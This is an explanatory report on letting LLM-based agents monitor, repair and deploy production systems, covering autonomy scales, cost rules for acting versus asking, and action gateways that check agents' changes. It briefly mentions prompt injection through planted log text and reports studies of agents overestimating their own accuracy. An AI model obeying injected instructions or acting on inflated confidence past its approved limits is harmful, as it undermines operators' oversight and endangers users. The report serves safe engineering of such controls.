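# Running production infrastructure with autonomous agents: monitoring, repair, deployment and compliance without a human in each decision

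## What it means to run production systems without a human in each decision

Running production infrastructure autonomously means letting software monitor live computer systems, fix their faults, deploy new versions of programs and update the systems to comply with changed rules, without a person approving each step. Production systems are the ones real users depend on, unlike test environments, where mistakes do little harm. Parts of this practice are decades old, but the operations agent is recent. It is a program built on a language model that works toward an operational goal, such as restoring a slow service, by choosing its own queries and actions on the live system.

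The work divides into four jobs. Monitoring means measuring how a system behaves and picking out the behaviour that needs a response. Remediation means responding to a fault, either with a mitigation, which restores service quickly but may not remove the cause, or with a repair, which removes the cause. Deployment means delivering a new version of a program to its users. Compliance means keeping the system's configuration within the rules set by laws, security standards and the company, even as those rules change.

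### One incident, handled by a person

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a payment service fault as an illustration. A company releases a new version of the service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, so the checkout service gets no answer in time and sends its requests again. The repeated requests add traffic, which slows payments further.

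Suppose this becomes urgent at three in the morning. The company has a service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for how the service should behave, such as 99.9% of payment requests succeeding in a month. A monitoring program compares measurements with the target and sends an alert when the service is at risk of missing it. The alert wakes the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that people use directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones.

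The engineer follows the runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of problem, and restarts the payment program. Payments speed up because the restart empties the memory, then slow down as it refills. The engineer looks through recent changes, finds the evening's deployment and orders a rollback, which returns the service to its earlier version. A developer must still fix the faulty release in the morning. Even after the rollback, Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its SLO again and the queues of work behind it have drained to an acceptable level.

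The engineer made five decisions in this story: that the alert was real, that a restart was worth trying, that the restart had failed, that the new release was the cause, and that the incident had ended.

### The same incident with no person deciding

Google has an agent, AI Operator, that can make all five decisions. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how it works. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the company's name for the discipline of keeping services running.) In the payment case, the cycle would go roughly like this. The alert reaches the agent first. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, through logs, the state of the running program and the services connected to it, and settles on a probable cause. It selects a mitigation, carries it out, waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If so,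 the cycle ends; if not, the agent investigates again, using the failed attempt as evidence, and tries something else. When it cannot find a cause, or the case lies outside its safe operating limits, it escalates the problem to a person, with everything it has found so far.

How long an agent waits before checking a repair matters. After a restart, the payment service with the memory leak looks healthy until its memory fills again, so an agent that checks after five minutes could close an incident that returns within the hour. The engineer working at three in the morning could make the same mistake.

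Google's AI Operator mitigates minor incidents on its own, but an engineer must accept its proposals for critical operations, which would presumably include a payment outage. Published autonomy scales grade systems by what the software may do on its own. Handling incidents without a person is even rarer outside Google. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found that fourteen only advise, six choose their own queries but change nothing, and two make changes within narrow limits.

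### Open loop and closed loop

Engineers use "open-loop" in conflicting senses. In control engineering, IEEE's *Open Loop Systems* defines an open-loop system as one that computes its commands from a target alone and never measures the output, so it cannot detect or correct a disturbance. For example, the timer of a traditional washing machine runs the programme to the end whether or not the clothes are clean.

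The software company Red Hat calls automation open-loop if it produces no feedback or its feedback waits for a person to act on it, and closed-loop if software acts on the feedback itself. ETSI (2024), the European telecommunications standards body, makes nearly the same distinction in a standard for managing mobile networks. Its control loop has four steps: monitor, analyse, decide and execute. The loop is open if a person intervenes in any of these steps, and its duration then depends on that person's availability and reaction time. It is closed if people only set goals and limits and are notified when the loop can no longer adjust by itself.

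From here on, open-loop operation means that no person decides in each cycle of detecting, deciding and acting, while the software still measures the results of its actions. The loop is open because it no longer runs through a person. ETSI and Red Hat would call this closed-loop, so anyone comparing vendors' documents has to check whether each one uses the term to refer to human involvement or to measurement.

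A deployment is dangerous when no engineer is watching and nothing measures the outcome. A script might order the payment rollback, receive confirmation that the cluster accepted the command, and stop there. In a chapter on the history of its automation, Google lists ways the rollout of a new version to a cluster of machines can be left incomplete. The files may arrive but not be installed, the installation may finish without a restart, or the restart may happen with no way to verify it. A script that never measures the outcome would record a success in each case, and with no engineer watching, the error would stand until customers complained.

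In a more damaging example from the same chapter, engineers had configured a very large cluster of Bigtable, Google's storage system, to leave the first disk of each twelve-disk machine unused. A year later, some automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no storage and was safe to wipe, and it wiped all of the cluster's data. Google survived the loss because it had live copies elsewhere. The automation had checked the first disk before acting, but not whether the machine held data on its other disks, and no person reviewed its conclusion before the deletion. Measuring the result afterwards would not have brought the data back, so actions of this kind have to be checked before they run.

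### From autonomic computing to agents

The ambition dates from 2001, when IBM published its *autonomic computing* manifesto, which named complexity as the main obstacle facing the industry. It forecast a shortage of skilled staff and argued that even a full staff would not be enough, because connected systems would need "responses faster than any human can deliver". The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. In one imagined scenario, a computing provider automates over 95% of its systems administration and keeps its administrators for exceptional problems.

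Kephart and Chess, two IBM researchers, gave the idea its standard structure in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). A program they called the autonomic manager controls a managed element, which could be a disk, a database or a whole service. It monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge for all four steps. Their example is close to the payment incident. An accounting system installs five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. After the rollback, a diagnostic component reads the logs, uses the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three is at fault, and sends a ticket to a developer.

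"The Vision of Autonomic Computing" describes a gradual shift to automation. Software would first collect information, then advise people, and finally act on lower-level decisions as people came to trust it. People would still set the goals, and automation would magnify any mistake in them. For example, if a payment service's SLO measured only response time, a system could meet it by rejecting every payment instantly.

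Much of the automation operators later built was more modest. Google describes the stages of automating failover, the switch from a failed main database to a standby copy. An engineer first does it by hand, then writes a private script, which colleagues fold into a shared one. Later the database comes with its own script, and finally it detects the problem and switches by itself. For Google's advertising database, the manual switch took 30 to 90 minutes, but the product needed it done in less than 30 seconds. A program called Decider, finished in 2009, met that limit 95% of the time.

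Red Hat's example of a self-healing system shows how such fixed automation works. Someone deletes the network route through which users reach an application. A monitoring product detects the problem and sends a message, and a rule engine uses the problem's identifier to find the matching playbook, a script of configuration steps. A second tool runs the playbook, the monitoring product confirms that the application is reachable again, and the ticket closes. The process needs no person, but it follows the same sequence every time and can fix only problems for which somebody has written a rule.

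Engineers first used machine learning in production systems to detect problems. Zhao and colleagues describe three generations of these programs. The first generation turns measurements and logs into a score for how abnormal the system looks. The second adds a map of which services depend on which, so it can better distinguish the original fault from its downstream effects. Most programs in both generations are still fixed pipelines that take a prepared input and produce a score or a ranking, and an engineer then works out what to do about it.

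In the third generation the path of the investigation depends on what turns up along the way. Zhao and colleagues write the agent's decision at time *t* as

*d*ₜ ~ π(*B*ₜ, *O*₀:ₜ, *G*ₜ, *K*ₜ, *T*, *P*)

where *B* is the agent's current view of the possible causes, *O* everything observed so far, *G* the map of dependencies, *K* operational knowledge such as runbooks and past incidents, *T* the catalogue of tools and *P* the permissions. The rule for choosing is π. The decision *d* may be another query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. One condition applies: if *d* is an action, it must belong to the set that the agent may perform without a new human decision. Further queries can make the agent surer of the cause, but they cannot enlarge that set.

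A script for slow payments restarts the service each time payments slow down, whereas an agent can respond to the second slowdown by checking what has changed since the day before. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic, regardless of how fluently it writes, if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, hypotheses that persist through the investigation, repeated choices about what to observe or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence.

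### What a language model adds, and what it makes less predictable

Much of what an on-call engineer uses is text written for people, such as runbooks, notes on past incidents, descriptions of changes, and error messages in logs. Older programs could match patterns in this text, but a language model can also interpret it, connect a sentence in a release note with a graph of rising memory use, and write the next query for whichever tool holds the answer. This is a large improvement for handling faults that nobody foresaw.

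Zhao and colleagues report that using language models directly to detect anomalies in logs or time series brings mixed gains at high cost. Cheaper specialised detectors therefore still score measurements continuously, and the language model is used once there is something to interpret.

Using a model makes operations less predictable. The sign ~ in the formula above stands for a draw from a probability distribution, so the same alert on two nights may lead to different queries and actions. The model can also produce a coherent but false explanation, with no sign of the error in its wording. Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that each step of AI Operator's investigation should be kept short, because over a long one the model may lose track of earlier findings or invent some. They also warn that the model's accuracy may drift, since production keeps changing after training ends, and that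 it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. Logs are an obvious place to plant them, because they often record whatever outsiders typed. A script has none of these weaknesses, although the Bigtable case shows that a predictable program can still be consistently wrong.

Google's AI Operator proposes a change, and separate software called an action gateway checks the proposal and can refuse it, so the model has no direct control over production systems.

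### Why operators want fewer human decisions

Speed is the oldest reason for not requiring a human in each decision. *Being On-Call* calculates that a service promising 99.99% availability can be down for about 13 minutes a quarter. An engineer who takes five minutes to answer an alert has used more than a third of that allowance before starting to investigate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an AI system's mistakes can spread much faster and further than a human operator's, which leaves even less time to respond when automation goes wrong.

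Yet the need for speed is at least as strong a reason to use scripts as to use agents. Decider contained no language model, and Google's current agents for adding context to an alert take around two minutes just to gather the facts. A script will be faster where operators can define the right response in advance. Agents have the advantage in incidents that would otherwise require waking someone up.

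There are also too many alerts. One fault can trigger them in every component that depends on the faulty one. Google found that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the written review and bug fixes, so a twelve-hour shift has room for two. According to Google's *Eliminating Toil*, the work grows at least as fast as the infrastructure. A stream of routine "disk full" messages can hide a serious one. Some of this load can be reduced without an agent. *Being On-Call* names misconfigured monitoring as a common cause, and the remedy is to group related alerts and silence the useless ones. It would help operators to do this before introducing an agent, since an agent that receives nine alerts for one fault may well investigate it nine times.

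The newest reason is the amount of code that AI now writes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that organisations are aiming for up to four times their former output. Although this is only a target, output is almost certainly rising, and each additional change could introduce a fault like the unbounded cache. Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady, and the white paper concludes that agents must therefore change production themselves. It adds that people who have to review several times as much code line by line get tired and start approving it without reading. The same could happen with approvals at three in the morning. In its earlier chapter on automation, Google had already objected to making an engineer press a button called "Allow system to continue to run" when the right response is well defined.

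## Choosing which actions an agent may take alone

An agent that can restart a program can often delete a database with the same tools and login. Operators therefore grant authority for each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. Google's AI Operator, for example, acts alone only on minor incidents. Nissist, one of the two systems with write access that Zhao and colleagues audited, carries out the actions its software supports and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents on Microsoft's cloud network whose level of trust can differ by incident category.

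An agent's good record with one action is weak evidence that it will handle a different one well. For example, an agent that has made 500 correct choices about which release to roll back may still have poor judgement about firewall rules.

### Four tests for an action

Before letting an agent take an action alone, an operator needs to know whether anyone could undo it, how much it could break, how fast it has to happen, and whether software can check that it worked.

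*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper's scale starts at R0, for calls that only read. R1 means exact restoration is possible, and R2 means a small, accepted difference remains. The default rules put destructive operations on a closed system in R3. R4 covers anything sent to outsiders and any call the classifier does not recognise.

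Even a successful undo can do harm. In one database test, an agent created a table and another user then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by dropping the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but also erased the other user's row. An agent that restores an hour-old configuration can likewise erase any changes an engineer has made since.

People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Sufi reviewed ratings for 148 tools with an AI model's help and agreed with the project's draft label for only 75. He rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did. Broad categories make the disagreement worse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, and it puts both changing permissions and deploying to production in one class rated irreversible. Most operations teams routinely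 roll back deployments, so they would want to split that class, perhaps keeping the irreversible rating for releases that alter stored data.

The second test is the blast radius, or how many users, machines or services an action could harm if it goes wrong. Malik's system estimates it from a map of the network: which services and customers depend on the device, whether the remaining devices can carry its load, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. The blast radius can change within hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means removing a group of machines from the load balancer so that they receive no more traffic. Draining is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak. When the risk is elevated, Google's action gateway turns a request to act alone into a request for approval. Waghmare and Sufi warn against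 using reversibility as a substitute for this test, since a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

Speed matters because a fault may spread while the agent waits for approval. The agent's actions also need to be measured, since nobody is watching. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to start with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. Frequency helps because a common action soon builds up a record.

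### Five actions put to the tests

An agent can reasonably restart a program on its own, one copy at a time. A restart can't be fully undone, because it erases whatever the process held in memory, including the requests it was serving and often the evidence of what went wrong. The loss is small if other copies of the program are running. In an example from *Run Modes*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its operations agent Azure SRE Agent, restarting a web application causes 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The agent can easily measure whether a restart worked, provided it keeps measuring long enough to notice a slow leak like the payment service's.

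Adding capacity is safer still. The agent can remove the new machines later, and simple autoscaling programs have long added capacity without approval. The risks are a higher bill and extra load on the systems the new machines depend on. Fifty extra copies of the payment service would open connections to the same database, which might then fail for everyone. A cap on the number of machines limits both risks.

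Draining a site sends its traffic to other sites, which gets users away from a fault before anyone knows the cause. The agent can reverse this by putting the site back in the load balancer. At a busy hour, though, the extra traffic can overload the remaining sites one after another. An agent should drain a site without asking a human only when measurements show enough spare capacity elsewhere.

Restoring an old firewall rule does not always undo the effects of the new one. If the new rule opened a port to the internet, an intruder may already have entered, and restoring the old rule does not remove the intruder. If the new rule blocked too much, it may have cut the agent's own connection, which a person then has to restore. Success is also hard to measure, because an undetected break-in does not appear on monitoring graphs. Most firewall changes should therefore wait for approval. A plausible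 exception is blocking a single attacking address for an hour with a rule that expires by itself.

Deleting a database is the clearest example of an action to deny an agent. Emergencies hardly ever require it, and restoring a backup doesn't recover changes made since the backup ran. As of May 2026, Microsoft blocked Azure SRE Agent from running any delete or remove command, in every mode, and sent users to its web portal instead. However, the block depends on the verb in the command, and Microsoft's documentation lists creating a role assignment, which gives someone access rights, among the ordinary write commands. Operators should classify commands by their effects, because a command with a harmless name can be dangerous.

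An action can pass all four tests and still be wrong for an unfamiliar incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy but keeps human review for actions that are novel, low-confidence, irreversible or high-impact.

### Three scales with different numbers

Three terms describe how much authority an agent has over an action. In approval mode, the agent investigates and proposes an action, which a person must approve before it runs. Under bounded autonomy, the agent can take pre-approved kinds of action within set limits, without approval for each one. Under full autonomy, the agent devises and carries out its own multi-step plans without approval.

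Published scales rate autonomy with numbered levels. Google's scale is based on how many of five functions software has taken over, from monitoring to directing its own work. Zhao and colleagues rate a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Malik's levels depend mostly on whether a person steps in before the action, afterwards or not at all.

| Authority | Papapanagiotou and colleagues (Google) | Zhao and colleagues | Malik (Microsoft) |
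|---|---|---|---|
| A person carries out every change | L0 Manual; L1 Assisted | L0 Offline analytic; L1 Copilot; L2 Read-only investigator | 0 Advisory |
| Approval mode | L2 Partial | L3 Supervised operator | 1 Supervised |
| Bounded autonomy | L3 High | L4 Bounded closed loop | 2 Monitored; 3 Autonomous |
| Full autonomy | L4 Full | No such level | 4 Self-improving (loose match) |

At level 3, a person approves each action on Zhao and colleagues' scale, but not on Google's or Malik's. Zhao and colleagues' level 4 allows only pre-approved, reversible actions, while Google's lets the agent improvise. Malik's top level is only loosely comparable because it describes an agent that rewrites its own procedures, not one that invents a plan during an incident. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of "level 4" without knowing which scale it refers to. From here on, this report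 refers to the levels by name instead of number.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of asking

For many actions the four tests conflict, and estimating the cost of each choice in dollars helps. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute, a person takes 15 minutes to approve an action, and the agent picks the wrong action 5% of the time. Waiting for approval then costs $15,000.

A wrong restart might cost $5,000, the equivalent of five more minutes of outage. With a 5% chance of being wrong, the agent risks an average of 0.05 × $5,000 = $250 by acting alone, so it should restart without asking. A wrong failover to a standby database might cost $400,000, because the standby lacks the latest payments and staff have to reconstruct them. At the same 5% chance, acting alone risks an average of 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000, so the agent should ask.

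In general, the agent should act alone when

*e* × *L* < *c* × *t*

where *e* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the cost of the outage per minute and *t* the minutes that approval takes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an equivalent rule as a threshold on the agent's chance of being right:

threshold = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

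For the failover, an agent must be right at least 96.25% of the time (1 − 15,000 ÷ 400,000) to act alone, so one that is right 95% of the time falls just short. For the restart, asking costs more than a mistake would, so the agent should act without asking, however often it is wrong.

The failover result also depends on how fast the approver answers. At five minutes, waiting costs $5,000 and asking is clearly better. At 20 minutes, asking and acting alone cost the same, and beyond that acting alone is cheaper. Choosing the cheaper option each time would give the agent more authority on nights when engineers are slow to respond, which many companies will not want. They could pay for a faster on-call response instead.

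Operators should put this rule in ordinary software rather than leave it to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and gave it an estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Its share of correct decisions about when to ask rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Turning on extended reasoning as well raised it to 78.8%. Further training on worked examples brought it to almost 100%, but the rule only compares two numbers, which ordinary software can do without any training.

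### When the numbers mislead

The calculation treats the 5% error rate as known, but an agent's own estimate is a poor source for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that another agent built on the same model had correctly changed a program, across 100 coding tasks. After inspecting the finished work, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, when 35% of the changes were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

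DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they tested, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but under individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

In the failover example, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points would meet the 96.25% threshold when its real chance was 86.25%. Acting alone would then save $15,000 but carry an expected loss of $55,000.

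Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and neither study tested live operations. Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent on whether its whole attempts succeeded turned even a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of failure. Still, it is safer to estimate *e* by counting the agent's past mistakes with that kind of action. Published averages are a poor substitute. For example, Malik reports unnecessary remediation in under 5% of cases but doesn't say how many cases there were, and the figure leaves out incidents that needed action but where the agent chose the wrong one.

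An agent's error rate is hard to estimate from past mistakes when the action is rare. Five mistakes in 100 failovers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 3.75%, and few companies fail over even 100 times in a year. Comparing the two costs is still enough to decide about the restart, because they differ by a factor of sixty. For the failover they differ by only a third, which is too close to decide the question, so a cautious operator keeps the approval.

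Approval is worth its cost only if the approver catches mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, builds this into the rule for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. At the final decision, the agent should hand over when its own chance of success is below

*q* − γ ÷ *L*

where *q* is the chance that the reviewer gets it right, γ the cost of asking and *L* the loss from a wrong result. The same formula works for a human approver. With the failover figures, asking pays only if the final decision is right more than 98.75% of the time. The agent alone makes five mistakes in 100, so the approver has to stop more than three out of every four wrong failovers, without rejecting any correct ones. An approver who catches only half of them makes asking cost $25,000, more than the $20,000 risk of letting the agent go ahead.

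People may well fall below that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. An engineer woken at night to approve a change is unlikely to do better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that companies test their own approvers by slipping proposals known to be wrong into the approval queue and counting how many they reject.

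An action with an acceptable average cost can also risk a loss that the company would not survive. Suppose one wrong restart in a thousand corrupts the stored payments and costs $50 million. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, this happens once in 20,000 restarts. It raises the average risk of acting alone from $250 to about $2,750, still far below the $15,000 cost of waiting, so the formula still favors letting the agent act. But a large operator might restart 20,000 processes in a year, and a $50 million loss could bankrupt it. It is better to find the machines on which a restart can corrupt data and exclude them from the agent's authority than to send every restart to a person.

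### How one product offers the choice

Azure SRE Agent lets customers choose between two run modes. Review mode is equivalent to approval mode: the agent proposes a change to the customer's cloud systems and waits for an administrator to select Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports what it did. This can come close to full autonomy, because the agent may run any permitted command that Microsoft has not blocked. It becomes bounded autonomy only once the customer adds limits.

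Microsoft lets customers set the mode in each incident response plan and restrict the plan by severity, affected service or words in the alert's title. Customers can therefore let the agent act alone on memory alerts for one service and require approval for everything else.

Microsoft has changed the default for these plans from Review to Autonomous. During the preview in 2025, it promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026, Microsoft still listed Review as the default for incident plans, and an overall setting of Review prevented any plan from having more autonomy. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default for incident plans and applied the overall setting only to plans with no mode of their own. Microsoft's setup guide, *Step 4*, still listed Autonomous as the default on 10 November 2026, and its instructions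 were to select Review. The default may have changed again, so it is worth checking the current page before setting up a plan.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but the default is Autonomous. This is less dangerous than it looks for a new agent, which has read-only access until someone grants it more. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action that people always approve, which is sound only if those people read the proposals before approving them.

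In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send an email or post to a Teams channel without approval, although Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in their least reversible class.

For finer control, Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that allow, ask about or deny commands matching a pattern, such as every command that deletes something. In Autonomous mode, the software approves "ask" requests automatically, so a customer who writes a rule to ask before each failover and then sets the incident plan to Autonomous will never be asked. A "deny" rule still holds in Autonomous mode unless an administrator's hook overrides it. A hook is a script or model that checks each command before it runs. Because hooks take priority over the run mode, a customer who wants the agent to restart services alone but wait for approval before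 a failover needs a hook that returns "ask".

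## Checking every action before and after it runs

An action can be unsafe at a given moment even if the agent has permission for that kind of action. For example, an agent may drain a site without human approval only when the other sites have spare capacity, and something other than the agent has to measure that capacity. Operators assign this check to the action gateway, which every change by an agent must pass through.

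Suppose a company runs its payment service at three sites. Payments start failing at one site, and an operations agent decides to drain it so that users go to the other two. At Google, such a request goes to a gateway called Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe in a white paper as working in three phases. First, the agent picks a mitigation from a filtered list and submits it for evaluation, and Actus fills in the missing details to produce a concrete plan. Actus then runs safety checks on the plan. After execution, it keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the mitigation worked. The white paper gives no figures for how often Actus refuses a request or how often an approved request did harm.

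### Who is asking, and for exactly what

The gateway has to establish which program sent each request. Google gives agents identities separate from any engineer's and grants them access on demand. An agent using its developer's login could reach everything the developer can, and according to the white paper, a single bad prompt might then bring down Google's global serving infrastructure. Separate identities don't show whether a change is a good idea, but they let the gateway refuse actions reserved for people and let investigators trace each change to the agent that made it.

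Azure SRE Agent also gets its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, that identity has no permissions unless the customer assigns it resource groups, which are named collections of cloud resources. When a read-only agent needs to change something, it can ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for one operation. Administrators can usually do far more than the agent, so these requests deserve closer review than ordinary approvals.

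Each permission should be narrow and brief. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a signed grant that covers one action on one target with exact parameters and works once. If the agent's request names site B when the grant names site A, the gateway rejects it. If two copies of the agent present the same grant, only one succeeds. In tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 single-use grants produced exactly one success per grant, although the tests ran on one machine against a mock target. The grant also needs an expiry time, so that a drain approved because of traffic levels at 3 a.m. cannot still run at 9 a.m. A precise grant can still be a mistake. When He and Yu deliberately set a permissive policy, the gateway let an undesirable change through.

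The request should be a form with fixed fields, not a free-form command. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses such a form for moving traffic away from an availability zone, a part of its infrastructure designed to fail independently of the others. Its *StartZonalShift* request has four required fields: the resource, the zone, a comment, and an expiry time, initially no more than 72 hours away. An agent can still name the wrong zone, but it can't attach a second command or leave the shift without an end date.

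*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) measured how much such forms help. One group of agents had free access to command-line tools. Another could use only seven typed actions, including restart, drain, scale and restore an earlier configuration, and every drain had to include the step to restore traffic. An action counted as harmful if it worsened response times or errors by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds. In 100 simulated incidents per group, agents with free access caused harm in 77 and those limited to typed actions in 24. Adding a second model to review the plans reduced that to 4. On a small live test system, agents caused harm in 90% of incidents with free access and in none with typed actions, but with only 30 incidents per group, the true rate for typed actions could be as high as 12%.

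The agents ran on GPT-4, and newer models would probably do less damage with free commands. The 24 harmful incidents are harder to attribute to the older model, because every action in them was well formed. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) points out that validating and executing a request with fixed code does not guarantee that the agent chose the right operation.

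### Checking the plan against the live system

Actus requires a dry run, which simulates an action to show what it would change. For the drain, it might list the load balancer entries that would disappear. That list would expose a misspelt name, or a request for "site A" that matches every site whose name begins with A. The system being changed has to support dry runs. Alibaba Cloud's *StartShiftLoadBalancerZones* (2020) documents a drain request with a dry-run flag, and the service will not remove a load balancer's last available zone.

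A dry run predicts how an action will change the configuration. It doesn't predict how users and other programs will react to that change. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) states that such checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written, but not whether the intended change is correct.

Actus also checks that the action relates to an open incident. An agent still working on an incident that engineers closed an hour ago would fail this check. The check confirms that something is wrong, but not that a drain would help.

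The capacity check matters most for a drain, and it is easy to get wrong. AWS rehearses zone failures by temporarily moving customers' traffic out of one zone, and it checks capacity before each rehearsal. For load balancers, AWS's *Capacity checks for practice runs* describes a test of whether healthy machines are spread evenly across the zones, so three zones that were all close to their limits would pass. A company therefore needs to check for itself that the remaining capacity can carry the load for as long as the drain lasts. A drain that runs from night until noon, for example, needs enough capacity for the noon traffic. The calculation shouldn't count machines that haven't been launched yet, because AWS's *Zonal services* warns that launching them takes time and that the current load could overwhelm the running machines in the meantime.

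Estimating the blast radius takes more than checking spare capacity at B and C, because other services may depend on something at site A. Bindschaedler calculated from records of Alibaba's systems that restarting one service affects a median of eight services and, in the worst case, 177. A gateway can map dependencies from such records, but if they are incomplete, it will underestimate the blast radius. Recording half of the requests revealed only 46% of the connections between services.

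In one of the two simulated cases in *OpenKedge* (2026), an agent tried to shut down a machine that it had inferred was unused. The gateway checked a live map of the machine's dependencies, found active ones and refused. Malik reports that Microsoft's network system blocks any action whose estimated blast radius exceeds a set threshold and escalates it to a person. He also reports that no autonomous action has ever exceeded its predicted blast radius, but does not say how many actions that covers.

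Actus requires approval for an action that an agent asked to take alone if the risk is elevated or production is in an abnormal state. This helps when an agent proposes a routine action under unusual conditions. It may work less well in a large outage, when dozens of approval requests could reach the same engineer at once. Operators could replay a past outage through their gateway to see how many approvals it would have required.

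### How two correct approvals cause an outage

Suppose each of the three sites can carry 50% of peak load. With *n* sites of capacity *c*, the service survives *k* drains if the remaining capacity covers the current load *ℓ*:

(*n* − *k*) × *c* ≥ *ℓ*

At peak, the load *ℓ* is 100%. Draining one site leaves 2 × 50% = 100%, just enough capacity. Draining two leaves 50%, so at least half of the payments fail, and probably more once customers start retrying. At night, when the load is 45% of peak, the company could lose two sites. AWS recommends the same proportions for surviving the loss of a zone. Under its advice, a service that needs six machines should run three in each of three zones, which is 50% more than it needs.

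Suppose that at peak load one agent asks to drain site A because payments are failing there, while a network agent asks to drain site B because of a faulty router. The gateway checks each request against live measurements. All three sites are still serving traffic, so either drain alone would leave two, and the gateway approves both. Within minutes site C is receiving twice the traffic it can carry.

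The same problem appears in He and Yu's example of a service that has three machines and needs two. Neither agent makes a mistake, and a more capable model wouldn't prevent the outage, because neither agent has information about the other's request. Single-use grants don't help either, because each agent holds its own valid grant.

The two requests need a shared lock, which makes one wait until the gateway has dealt with the other. A lock on site A doesn't conflict with a lock on site B, so the shared lock has to cover the payment service's total capacity, which both drains affect. Bindschaedler's gateway can lock a single service, a group of services or a whole cluster, and it handles requests with overlapping locks one at a time.

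Taking turns is still not enough, because existing connections can take a few minutes to finish after a drain begins, according to AWS. If the gateway releases the lock as soon as it has sent the first command, it may still count three busy, healthy sites when it checks the second request. The gateway should therefore subtract site A's capacity when it approves the first request and keep it subtracted until measurements confirm that the site is back. The second request then fails the test, because (3 − 2) × 50% is less than 100%. He and Yu call for shared reservations of this kind but have not tested them.

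A check can also go out of date between approval and execution. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this happened in the AWS outage of October 2025. Bindschaedler's gateway tests its conditions again as it commits the change. He and Yu want the target system to test the condition and make the change in one indivisible step.

Rate limits protect against errors that no capacity formula covers. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google rule that allows at most 1% of a certain kind of load balancer in each data centre to be sent for decommissioning per hour. If the program choosing the machines is wrong, engineers have time to notice. Such a limit can also delay urgent work, such as a security patch that every machine needs today, so Google let engineers override a rule for a limited time, with the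 override expiring automatically.

Locks, reservations and limits depend on a single record of all actions in progress, including those of engineers and older automation. If an engineer takes site B out for maintenance without going through the gateway, the next drain can cause the same outage. AWS's *Precedence for zonal shifts* shows one way to settle such conflicts. Only one traffic shift can be in effect for a resource at a time, and one that a customer starts by hand generally takes precedence over an automatic one. Because the rule applies per resource, two load balancers serving the same application could presumably still send traffic away from different zones. InfoQ (2024) quotes AWS as saying that it limits the shifts it starts itself to one zone at a time.

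Actus also checks for concurrent actions. Google doesn't explain whether Actus reserves capacity or only looks for another action on the same target, and the difference matters a lot for sites A and B.

### Running the drain and measuring the result

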